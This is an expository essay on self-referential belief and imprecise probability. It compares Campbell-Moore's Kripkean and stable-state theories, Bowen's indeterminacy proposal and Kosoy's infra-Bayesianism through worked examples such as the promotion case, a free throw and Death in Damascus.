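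She never decides λ, because she would have to decide λ first. She also never decides the truth-teller, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself true, although she could add either answer without contradiction.

Whether the reasoner decides a sentence can depend on ordinary facts. In an example of Kripke's that Bowen discusses, Jones's only assertion about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. One of Nixon's assertions is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If most of Nixon's other assertions are clearly false, the reasoner accepts what Jones said and then what Nixon said about Jones. But if half of the others are true and half are false, each man's remark depends on the other's, and both stay undecided.

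The process must end because each step is monotone, which means that having more decisions at one stage never removes any at the next. Later stages therefore only add decisions. After infinitely many stages, the reasoner pools everything she has decided and continues. Set theory allows more stages than there are sentences, so eventually a stage adds nothing. At this stage, called a fixed point, the reasoner treats "A is true" exactly as she treats A. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) notes that monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for a fixed point.

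### A range of probabilities over possible worlds

To decide whether a sentence has a probability of at least 1/2, a reasoner has to evaluate it in other possible worlds as well as the actual one. Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper therefore applies Kripke's stages to a set of possible worlds. In each world, the agent's beliefs are a distribution of weight over these worlds.

Suppose an urn contains 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a blue ball, and the agent learns only that it is not yellow. She gives equal weight, 1/2 each, to the world where the ball is blue and the world where it is red. The first stage settles the colour of the ball in each world, the second settles that her credence in blue is 1/2, and the third settles that she is certain of this. Such claims, which rest on facts that involve neither truth nor probability, keep their precise probabilities.

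Under the rule for other claims, "The probability of A is at least r" becomes true once the worlds where A is true have a total weight of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where A is false have a total weight above 1 − r.

For example, suppose there are three worlds with a weight of 1/3 each, and A is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. The probability of A is at least 0.3, because the world where A is true has a weight of 1/3. It is not at least 0.7, because the world where A is false has more than 0.3 of the weight. Whether it is at least 0.5 stays undecided, because that depends on the third world. If no later stage decides A in the third world, A has a range of probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3.

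The sentence π is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is not at least 1/2. The same rule leaves π undecided in every world, and the agent's credence range for π is from 0 to 1.

Under this method, λ is undecided in every world, so "λ or not λ" is too. Its probability is therefore the range from 0 to 1, which violates the probability axioms, since they require it to be 1. "0 = 0 or λ" still has probability 1. In return, the status of a compound sentence depends only on the status of its parts. The method also avoids the difficulty that Christiano's theory has with claims about infinitely many numbers, provided that the weights over worlds satisfy the usual addition rule for infinitely many worlds.

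*An Order-Theoretic Approach to Kripkean Theories of Probability and Truth* generalises the construction from strong Kleene to other rules for compound sentences, including a scheme with four truth values.

### Introspection through a truth predicate

Campbell-Moore finishes with a step called closing off, which restores classical logic to the final description of the world. After this step, the truth and probability predicates apply only where the stages reached a positive decision. The stages never reached one for "The probability of π is at least 1/2", so closing off makes that sentence false and π true. But the agent's credence in π still ranges from 0 to 1, so she is not certain of a true claim about her own credence.

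The original principle of negative introspection would require her to be certain of it and bring back the contradiction. Campbell-Moore therefore restates both introspection principles with Kripke's truth predicate:

- If it is true that the agent's credence in A is at least r, she has credence 1 that it is at least r.
- If it is true that her credence in A is not at least r, she has credence 1 that it is not.

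"True" here applies only to what the stages have settled. They never settle whether the credence in π is at least 1/2, so neither principle applies to that question. They do settle the question for the blue ball, so the agent can still introspect on that credence. Campbell-Moore proves that the restated principles hold whenever the agent gives all her weight to worlds where she has the same beliefs.

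Under the repair, the agent keeps introspection for ordinary claims but loses it for the claims that caused the problem. This is a real concession, because anyone who knows the closed-off description can tell that the agent's credence in π is not at least 1/2, but she can't be certain of that herself.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a contradiction from a minimal set of axioms and the principle that an agent who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it. The proof uses a sentence that is true exactly when its probability is not 1. Merely weakening the other axioms therefore does not avoid the contradiction. But the proof also assumes that the agent is certain of whatever the principle helps to prove, so the principle might still be true of an agent who is not certain of everything that follows from it.

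### Stable states

In her thesis, Campbell-Moore also develops a version in which the agent's belief state is a set of probability assignments. Each assignment obeys classical logic and the probability axioms, so "π or not π" has probability 1 under all of them.

The theory re-evaluates a single assignment as follows:

1. In each world, it determines which sentences are true if "the agent's credence" refers to that assignment.
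2. The new credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where the sentence is true.

In the theory, re-evaluating a set means re-evaluating each member and collecting the results. A stable state is a set that re-evaluation leaves unchanged.

The table gives the results for three examples. For π and the handstand, the agent already knows every fact that does not depend on her credences, so there is only one world.

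| Claim | New credence if the old one was below 1/2 | New credence if the old one was at least 1/2 | Stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 1 | 0 | {0, 1} |
| The handstand succeeds | 0 | 1 | {0}, {1} and {0, 1} |
| The free throw succeeds | 1 | 0.1 | {0.1, 1} |

Re-evaluating π turns a credence of 0 into 1 and a credence of 1 into 0, so the set {0, 1} stays the same. A credence of 0.3 cannot belong to a stable state, because re-evaluation never produces it.

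In the handstand example, where the agent succeeds only if it is confident, credences of 0 and 1 in success are each stable on their own. The set {0, 1} is also stable, so an agent could have an imprecise credence even though a precise one would work.

The free throw example, which Campbell-Moore adapts from Caie, combines self-reference with ordinary uncertainty. In a world with weight 0.1, the throw succeeds whatever the agent believes. In another with weight 0.9, it succeeds only if her credence that it will succeed is below 1/2. If her credence is 0.1, the throw succeeds in both worlds, so the new credence is 1. If her credence is 1, the throw succeeds only in the first world, so the new credence is 0.1. The 2015 method would give the whole range from 0.1 to 1.

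These cases without a stable number depend on a sharp threshold. Bowen describes Greaves's original version of the promotion example, in which Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will be promoted, so a credence of 1/2 matches the chance. In another of Bowen's examples, a stranded climber's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his credence that he will succeed, so every credence matches the chance.

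### Whether a stable state always exists

Campbell-Moore argues that stable states exist in general because re-evaluation is monotone, meaning that a larger set never gives a smaller result. But the empty set is also stable, so this argument does not guarantee that the agent has a non-empty stable state.

A non-empty stable state exists if there are finitely many worlds and the agent considers only a finite group of sentences about one another's probabilities. Re-evaluation then has finitely many possible results, so if the agent keeps re-evaluating, the results must eventually repeat. The assignments in the repeating cycle form a stable state.

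The whole language can be a harder case. Consider an agent with one possible world, as in the example of π, whose language describes the ordinary natural numbers. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "G is not certain, or it is not certain that G is certain, or the same is true after some larger finite number of repetitions". In a non-empty stable state, every member comes from re-evaluating some member, so an endless chain leads back from each one. A sentence is certain under a member exactly when it is true under the previous member in the chain. So G is true under a member exactly when it is false under at least one member further back.

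This is impossible. If G were true all the way back, no member would have a false case behind it, so G would be false. If G is false under some member, it must be true under every member further back. But those members would also have no false case behind them, so G would be false under them too. Only the empty set is stable for this agent. The worked examples avoid the problem because each considers a single sentence, but a general theory would have to restrict the language, allow non-standard numbers or change the definition of stability.

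### The case for an imprecise credence

Campbell-Moore takes the existence of a non-empty stable state as a reason for the agent to be imprecise. Re-evaluation applies the accuracy rule that she proposed in place of Caie's, and by that rule no precise credence in π looks best to an agent who has it. The set {0, 1} as a whole avoids this defect, because each of its members looks best to an agent who has the other. In *Imprecise probabilities and undermining scenarios*, the abstract of a talk, Campbell-Moore (2018) wrote, "I suggest that in such scenarios you should adopt imprecise probabilities".

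Self-reference differs from the usual reasons for imprecise credences. One of these, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is that a single probability function is an unrealistic idealisation of belief. Campbell-Moore's thesis also mentions vague evidence and possibilities that a person cannot compare. None of these reasons applies to an ideal agent who knows every other fact about her promotion, yet she still has no stable credence.

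The argument depends on treating the set as the agent's actual state of belief. Some philosophers take a set of credences to mean that the agent has one of them, but that it is indeterminate which. That reading fails for {0, 1}, because whichever number was the agent's real credence would undermine itself. In *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, Bowen (2023) discusses the intersectionist interpretation, which she had defended in her thesis and on which the whole set represents a determinate attitude.

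Bowen says the right attitude to π is suspended judgment, which means the agent doesn't find π more likely than its negation, less likely, or equally likely. Bowen represents this by an interval with one end below 1/2 and the other above it, and for π she uses the interval from 0 to 1. That interval is not stable in Campbell-Moore's sense, because re-evaluation reduces it to {0, 1}. Bowen defends the interval by arguing that an agent who has suspended judgment has no attitude from which to infer that π is true or that it is false.

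A defender of precise credences could object that Campbell-Moore has changed the standard. A precise credence has to come out best when evaluated using that same credence, while a member of a set only has to come out best when evaluated using some member of the set. The set {0, 1} contains exactly the two values the precise agent alternates between, so it could describe her instability without resolving it. The reply to this objection depends on whether the agent can recognise the whole set as her own belief state and remain satisfied with it.

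### Spencer's challenge

According to Campbell-Moore, Jack Spencer pointed out that if the agent's state of mind is the whole set, an introspective agent should be able to recognise that. She can then consider claims about the set itself, and the contradiction returns.

Campbell-Moore's semantics avoids these claims because it interprets "the agent's credence" through one member of the set at a time. In her example, Ann's credence that a coin landed heads is {0.1, 0.9}, and Owen knows this. The claim that Ann's credence is below 1/2 is true for 0.1 and false for 0.9, so Owen's credence in that claim is {0, 1}. He becomes imprecise just by thinking about Ann's credence, even though he knows exactly what it is. In a language that could describe her state, he would be certain that one member of her set is below 1/2 and the other is above.

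Bowen formulates a sentence of this more expressive kind. Call it β, and let it be true exactly when every member of the agent's set gives β a credence below 1/2. Suppose the agent is certain of what her set is:

- If every member is below 1/2, β is true. She can work this out, so every member should be 1.
- If at least one member is 1/2 or more, β is false. She can work this out too, so every member should be 0, which is below 1/2.

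The set {0, 1} solved the problem for π but fails for β, because it contains 1, which makes β false. The set should then contain only 0, but that makes β true. So no set is stable for β, just as no single number was stable for π.

The same problem can arise without a formal language. The description of Alice's case gives a rule for her boss's reaction only when her credence is a single number, so the semantics leaves his reaction to {0, 1} open. But the actual boss must either promote her or not. If she comes across as unsure and he promotes her, she can foresee the promotion and should be certain of it. If he does not, she can foresee that as well.

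Bowen rejects two ways of avoiding β. One is to ban it from the language, which would also exclude ordinary claims about what people believe. The other is to deny that the agent has good access to her own attitudes. Bowen thinks a rational agent may sometimes have poor access, but finds it implausible that rationality requires this.

She herself proposes that it should be indeterminate which set represents the agent's attitude to β. She represents this with a set of sets, some of which make β true and some of which do not. She treats each of these sets as one acceptable way of making the agent's attitude precise, which is the reading that failed when applied to the members of {0, 1}. The agent can be certain of her determinate attitudes, but we should not expect her to be certain of indeterminate ones.

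A further sentence can refer to that indeterminacy, and Bowen answers it with a set of sets of sets, so the process has no end. She argues that this is harmless because the agent responds the same way each time, by having no determinate attitude at that level. She compares this to someone's attitude to a colour patch on the border of red, which can be vague at many levels without requiring complicated thought.

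Bowen's solution also requires rejecting the principle that whatever is determinate is determinately so. Under that principle, repeated uses of "determinately" would reduce to one, and the later sentences would again have no solution. Like Campbell-Moore's truth predicate, her proposal limits introspection to settled matters, so neither gives an agent complete knowledge of its own state.

Campbell-Moore left Spencer's challenge for future research. Her University of Bristol page, *Dr Catrin Campbell-Moore*, lists a project on undermining beliefs and imprecise probabilities that she led from 2019 to 2022, and a chapter dated April 2026, "Epistemic Dilemmas, Undermining Scenarios and Determinate Recommendations".

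### Acting on a stable state

An agent with an unstable credence can lose money by betting on it. If her credence in π is 0.3, π is true, and she loses 70 cents if she sells a one-dollar ticket on π for 30 cents, the price she considers fair. If her credence is 0.6, π is false, and she loses 60 cents if she buys the ticket for 60 cents. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such cases an agent should not bet with her credences.

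The theory of stable states does not include a decision rule, but maximin would give sensible results for these bets. With the credence {0, 1}, a ticket on π and a ticket against it each have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent pays nothing for either alone. With {0.1, 1}, she pays up to 10 cents for a dollar ticket on the free throw. If the weights of the two worlds are the real chances, the throw succeeds with probability either 0.1 or 1 however her state of mind affects it, so she never loses money on average at this price.

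The handstand case is less favourable to the theory. Suppose that success is worth 1, a fall is worth −1 and not trying is worth 0. With the credence {1}, the agent tries and succeeds. With {0} or {0, 1}, not trying is the maximin choice. All three credences are stable, so stability gives her no reason to adopt {1}, the only one that would lead her to do a handstand.

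## Two different reasons for giving up precise credences

An infra-Bayesian agent and an agent thinking about π can have similar-looking credences. Suppose an infra-Bayesian hypothesis says that every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it. The hypothesis doesn't constrain the next odd-numbered bit, so the probability that this bit is a 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. The stable credence in the claim about π is {0, 1}. Under maximin, neither agent will pay anything for a ticket on its claim or on the claim's negation. They differ in what would make their credences more precise.

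### What the set describes, and what could shrink it

For the odd bit, the set is an incomplete description of the world. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes a convex set as a property that the world might have, and the hypothesis is true if the world has it. The hypothesis omits whatever fact about the source determines how likely a 1 is. If the agent learns that the source produces a 1 with probability 0.6, it can replace the range with that number. A faster computer may also help by letting the agent use a more detailed hypothesis.

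In the case of π, the agent already knows every fact that doesn't depend on her own credences, so her description of the world leaves nothing out. More evidence or computing power wouldn't reduce {0, 1} to one number. The set comes from the search for a state of belief that doesn't undermine itself, a search Campbell-Moore continued in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021).

The two theories also need different starting points. Infra-Bayesianism needs a true partial hypothesis but doesn't require the agent to list the possible worlds. The theory of stable states begins with such a list and normally gives each world a precise weight. It therefore assumes that the agent has the complete description that infra-Bayesianism was designed to do without.

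Campbell-Moore also develops a version with imprecise weights, for agents who reason about one another. She illustrates it with an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are yellow and the other 60 are red or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble and tells Rosie only whether it is red. If it isn't red, Rosie's credence that it is blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

This version allows both kinds of imprecision in a single credence. In the free-throw example, the throw succeeds in one world whatever the agent believes, and in the other only if her credence in success is below 1/2. Suppose she knows only that the first world's weight is between 0.1 and 0.3. Re-evaluation turns any credence below 1/2 into 1, and any other credence into every value from 0.1 to 0.3. The stable state therefore contains 1 and every number from 0.1 to 0.3. Evidence about the weight could narrow the interval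 to a single number, but it could not remove the gap between that number and 1.

Stable states do not include a decision rule, whereas infra-Bayesianism needs maximin even to represent a predictor. It counts a contradicted prediction as the best possible outcome, but an agent that judged policies by their best case would have to count it as the worst.

### The dispute over convexity

Infra-Bayesianism includes the averages of a set's members, whereas Campbell-Moore leaves them out. One argument for including them is that nobody could tell the set {0, 1} from the interval from 0 to 1 by watching the agent trade, since both give the same highest buying price and lowest selling price for a ticket on π. Conditional bets, which are cancelled if some condition fails, could distinguish some sets from their convex hulls. Campbell-Moore doesn't rely on such bets, because conditional probabilities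 cause problems of their own in languages with self-reference.

In infra-Bayesianism, the averages never affect a choice. The program by Aryal and colleagues stores a list of corners. Like {0, 1}, this list is not convex, but it also represents all the averages.

Campbell-Moore's main objection to the averages is that they don't look best to an agent with any credence in the set. Each member of {0, 1} looks best to an agent who has the other, but a credence of 0.4 in π doesn't look best to an agent with any credence. The convex hull has only the weaker property that every member is an average of credences that each look best to an agent with some credence in the hull. She finds this much less appealing and recommends keeping the non-convex sets.

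So far, the choice between {0, 1} and its hull affects only how we interpret the agent's beliefs. It can also affect what she does if she considers a second claim about herself. Let M be the claim that her credence in π is between 1/4 and 3/4. M is false under both members of {0, 1}, so her credence in M is 0, and she will pay up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if M is false.

Now suppose she adds the averages. One average has a credence of 1/2 in π and 0 in M. M is true under that assignment, so re-evaluation gives M a credence of 1, which no member of the hull had. If she adds the new assignments and then all their averages, her credence in M ends up ranging from 0 to 1, and she will pay nothing for the same ticket.

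This doesn't refute the infra-Bayesian argument that averages are harmless. That argument assumes that the payoff in each outcome doesn't depend on which distribution the agent uses, so averaging two distributions also averages their expected payoffs. The assumption holds for bets on urns and bit sequences but fails for M, because whether M is true depends on the agent's credence and changes abruptly at credences of 1/4 and 3/4.

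Filling the gap between values is natural for frequencies that never settle, but artificial for a credence that jumps when π is re-evaluated. One defence of infra-Bayesianism is that it can describe a sequence whose frequencies never settle, using the convex hull of all the values that the frequencies keep approaching. Suppose the proportion of heads keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. One more toss changes the proportion after n tosses by at most 1/(n + 1), so on every swing it passes close to every value in between. The hull therefore contains only values that the frequencies keep approaching. Re-evaluating π, however, moves the credence straight from 0 to 1, so filling that gap would add values that never occur.

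### A logic of convex sets

Kosoy has proposed a logic whose statements are convex sets. In her account on AXRP, "and" means taking the intersection of two sets, and "or" means taking the convex hull of their union. Statements of ordinary logic can be translated into this logic, where they combine as they did before. For example, "the ball is red or blue" becomes the set of all distributions that give those two colours a total probability of 1. The new logic also has counterparts of "for all" and "there exists".

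The aim is to let an agent write hypotheses about complicated environments as formulas, whose structure might make them easier to learn. Ordinary logic often requires too much computation for this. No known efficient method can tell whether an arbitrary formula of propositional logic can be true, and for first-order logic no algorithm can always decide this. Kosoy hoped that the new logic would be easier to compute with under some assumptions, but in 2021 she had proved nothing about this.

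A satisfactory semantics would define what every formula means and which inferences are valid. An example with a coin shows why that is difficult. Let "the coin is fair" mean that the probability of heads is 0.5, "heads is certain" that it is 1, and "tails is certain" that it is 0. "Heads is certain or tails is certain" becomes the hull of 0 and 1, which contains every probability. Adding "and the coin is fair" leaves 0.5. But "the coin is fair and heads is certain" and "the coin is fair and tails is certain" are both contradictions, and joining them with "or" gives another contradiction. In classical logic, the distributive law would require the two results to agree, but Kosoy acknowledges that the law fails here.

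Intersection is also very sensitive to small errors. "The probability of heads is 0.5" contradicts "the probability of heads is 0.500001", and an agent that estimates probabilities from data can't rule out errors that small. Because infra-Bayesianism counts a contradiction as the best possible outcome, such an error could make a bad policy look perfect.

π is also hard to express in the logic. The negation of "the probability is at least 1/2" should cover only the probabilities below 1/2. But a closed set must include its boundary, so the negation would also allow exactly 1/2, and the statement and its negation could both hold. Campbell-Moore's solution is no easier to express, because "the credence is 0 or the credence is 1" becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1, including the values in between that she wanted to rule out.

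### Whether self-reference is a special case of non-realizability

Kosoy compares an agent's inability to model itself to the self-referential paradoxes of logic, and says on AXRP that one can also view it as "a special case of non-realizability". Two examples, a tiny world with self-reference and a vast world without it, help to test this claim.

The tiny world contains only Alice, her boss and the promotion, and Alice knows the boss's rule. She gives some weight to each of two hypotheses, that she will get the promotion and that she won't. One of them must be true, so this one-off problem is realizable by the usual definition. Yet no precise credence is stable. The usual definition assumes that the agent's beliefs don't affect the true environment, but here the outcome depends on Alice's credence.

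Kosoy's claim is easier to defend if the boss makes a new decision every year. Suppose Alice is a Bayesian and one of her hypotheses is the exact sequence of decisions the boss will make. If its prior weight is w, her total logarithmic score can never fall more than ln(1/w) below a perfect score. But the boss promotes her if her credence in promotion is below 1/2 and refuses otherwise. She therefore never gives the actual decision a probability above 1/2, so she loses at least ln 2, or about 0.693, every year.

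If the true sequence had a weight of one in a thousand, she could lose at most about 6.91, but she loses at least 6.93 in ten years, so it can't have had that weight. The same argument rules out any weight above zero, because a smaller weight only takes more years to rule out. So self-reference makes the repeated problem non-realizable, even though the boss follows one simple rule. A faster computer doesn't help, because the boss responds to whatever credence it calculates.

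Suppose Alice predicts promotion with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k promotions in n years. Her credence starts at 1/2, so the boss refuses to promote her. Her credence then falls to 1/3, so he promotes her. That returns it to 1/2, so he refuses again, and the decisions alternate forever. An outsider would soon see the pattern, but if Alice began to predict it confidently, the boss would stop following it.

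Kosoy is therefore right that self-reference can leave an agent without a true hypothesis. But the infra-Bayesian remedy is to find properties of the world that the agent can rely on, and in this case the next decision has no property that holds regardless of what Alice believes. Any set that is sure to contain the truth must allow both promotion and refusal, and more years of data won't narrow it.

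One reason is that the world can be too large for an agent to model completely. Suppose an agent observes a distant star system and records 300 yes-or-no readings each night. Specifying a complete probability distribution over one night's readings takes 2^300 − 1 numbers, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. The agent can't consider every such distribution, but its credences don't affect the star system. A partial hypothesis about ten of the readings can be true and useful, and an agent with a larger computer could extend it to twenty.

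Campbell-Moore's method has nothing to correct in this world. If someone supplied the possible worlds and their weights, re-evaluation would give each claim about the readings a single stable probability, whatever credence the agent started with. The agent's difficulty is that it can't write them down.

### Whether infra-Bayesianism simply leaves π out

Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism is "the correct language to use in any situation when you have something reflective". A sceptic could reply that the theory avoids π only because it can't express π. A hypothesis describes what the agent observes after its actions and may depend on the agent's policy, but it doesn't refer to the agent's credences. Campbell-Moore objected to languages that exclude self-reference because they also exclude ordinary claims about what people believe, and the same objection seems to apply here. For example,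 Alice's boss responds to how confident she is, and her confidence might not show in anything she chooses to do.

But credences often affect choices, and when they do, infra-Bayesianism can represent the problem. Suppose the boss offers Alice a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if she gets the promotion. He promotes her if and only if he foresees that she will refuse the ticket. If she expects to refuse, she is sure she will get the promotion, so she wants to buy the ticket. If she expects to buy, she is sure she won't get the promotion, so she wants to refuse.

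For an infra-Bayesian agent, the law assigns no promotion and a loss of 50 cents to the policy of buying the ticket, and a promotion to the policy of refusing it. The agent refuses and has no reason to reconsider. It never considers what the ticket would be worth if it bought the ticket and still got the promotion. So the theory gives the agent an answer instead of only excluding the problem, although this version replaces Alice's credence with a choice.

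Kosoy also describes an extension, Turing reinforcement learning, that can restore credences. The agent can use a computer that runs any program, and it treats the computer as part of its environment. The agent can then learn facts about programs, including any mathematics that finite programs can express. She suggests using this for a version of counterfactual mugging in which the result of a calculation replaces the coin toss.

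One of those programs might calculate the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the computer is fast enough to run a program that finds the lower end of the agent's probability range for the claim "this program will print 1", then prints 1 if the lower end is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the agent's range is 0.4 to 1, the program prints 1. The true probability of printing 1 is then 1, which is in the range, so the agent's belief is true. If the range were 0.5 to 1, the program would print 0 and the belief would be false.

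The agent can therefore have a true belief about a claim much like π. But if it knows that its range is 0.4 to 1, it can work out that the program will print 1. It should then narrow the range to exactly 1, which would make the program print 0. Infra-Bayesianism avoids the contradiction because it has no introspection principle that requires the agent to take this step. The sceptic is right that the theory leaves something out, but richer observations alone would not bring back the contradiction. The agent would also have to know its own beliefs and draw conclusions from them.

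### Death in Damascus

In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must spend tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city the agent will choose and is waiting there, so the agent survives only if the prediction is wrong. The calculations below are this report's own, and they apply the published definitions of both theories to this problem.

Suppose first that the agent can't randomise and that Death predicts perfectly. Let the loss be 1 for dying and 0 for surviving. If the infra-Bayesian agent goes to Aleppo and Death predicted Aleppo, the loss is 1. If Death predicted Damascus, going to Aleppo contradicts the prediction, so this case gets zero weight and contributes a loss of 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 1 for Aleppo and, by symmetry, 1 for Damascus. The agent is correctly indifferent between the cities, because it will die in either. It also has no reason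 to switch after choosing, since it doesn't assume that Death would stay where he was.

The theory of stable states needs a rule that connects credences to actions. Suppose the agent goes to the city where she thinks Death is less likely to be, and to Damascus if the two are equally likely. Let S be the claim that Death is in Aleppo. If her credence in S is below 1/2, she goes to Aleppo, so Death is there and S is true. Otherwise, she goes to Damascus, so Death is there and S is false. So S, like π, is true exactly when her credence in it is below 1/2, and the stable state is {0, 1}.

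If Death is right only 90% of the time, a credence below 1/2 in S leads to a new credence of 0.9, and any other credence leads to 0.1. The stable state is then {0.1, 0.9}. The two values move closer together as Death becomes less reliable and meet at 1/2 when he is only guessing.

If Death knows that the agent will choose a city by tossing a fair coin but can't foresee how it will land, the agent survives half the time wherever Death waits. An infra-Bayesian agent with access to such a coin uses it, because it reduces the worst-case loss from 1 to 1/2. An agent with the credence {0, 1} in S would also toss the coin if she used maximin, because her worst-case chance of survival is 0 if she picks either city outright.

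But once she decides to toss the coin, {0, 1} no longer describes her situation. S was equivalent to a claim about her credence only because her credence determined which city she went to. Suppose she tosses the coin whenever her credence in S is exactly 1/2, and Death responds to such an agent by going to each city half the time. A credence of 1/2 in S is then accurate and stable. This solution doesn't work for π, because π is false when the agent's credence in it is exactly 1/2, whereas an action can be random at that credence.

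The model should let Death predict that the agent will toss a coin, and treat the result of the toss as an observation. Suppose surviving has a loss of 0.4, perhaps because the agent would still have to live in hiding, and the agent can avoid both cities for a certain loss of 0.6. Tossing the coin has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7, so the agent should avoid both cities. The model gets this right because an escape doesn't contradict Death's prediction and so keeps its loss of 0.4. If the model lets Death predict only a definite city, every escape contradicts his prediction and counts as a loss of 0. The coin then appears to have an expected loss of 0.5, and the agent wrongly tosses it.

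If the problem is symmetrical, several methods lead to flipping a fair coin. They give different answers if surviving in Aleppo is worth 1, surviving in Damascus is worth 0.5 and dying is worth 0. Let p be the probability that the agent goes to Aleppo. A perfectly accurate version of the predictor that Aryal and colleagues used for Newcomb's problem would predict Aleppo with the same probability p. The table compares this predictor with a Death who might be in either city, with no known connection to p.

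| Probability of going to Aleppo | Guaranteed value if Death may be in either city | Value if Death also goes to Aleppo with probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent knows only that Death may be in either city, maximin selects p = 1/3. If its law also specifies how Death responds to the policy, the value is p(1 − p) + 0.5p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The second agent does better because its hypothesis contains more information about Death.

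An agent who treats Death's location as settled while deliberating may reach 2/3 instead. Aleppo is then worth 1/3 to her, because Death is absent from it with probability 1/3, and Damascus is also worth 1/3 (2/3 × 0.5). Damascus looks better above 2/3 and Aleppo looks better below it, so she has no reason to move away from 2/3 or to choose one city over the other. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines why Huttegger's model of deliberation, which is based on work by Skyrms, stays irresolute in this problem. It also concludes that reconciling causal and evidential decision theory requires more questionable assumptions here than in Newcomb's problem.

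The unequal rewards don't change the stable state. The agent now goes to Aleppo if her credence in S is below 2/3, but a credence of 0 still leads to 1 and a credence of 1 to 0. Maximin applied to {0, 1} gives a probability of 1/3 for Aleppo, as it does for the infra-Bayesian agent that knows only that Death may be in either city. To find the better policy of 1/2, she would need to know how Death responds to each probability she might choose, and {0, 1} doesn't contain that information.
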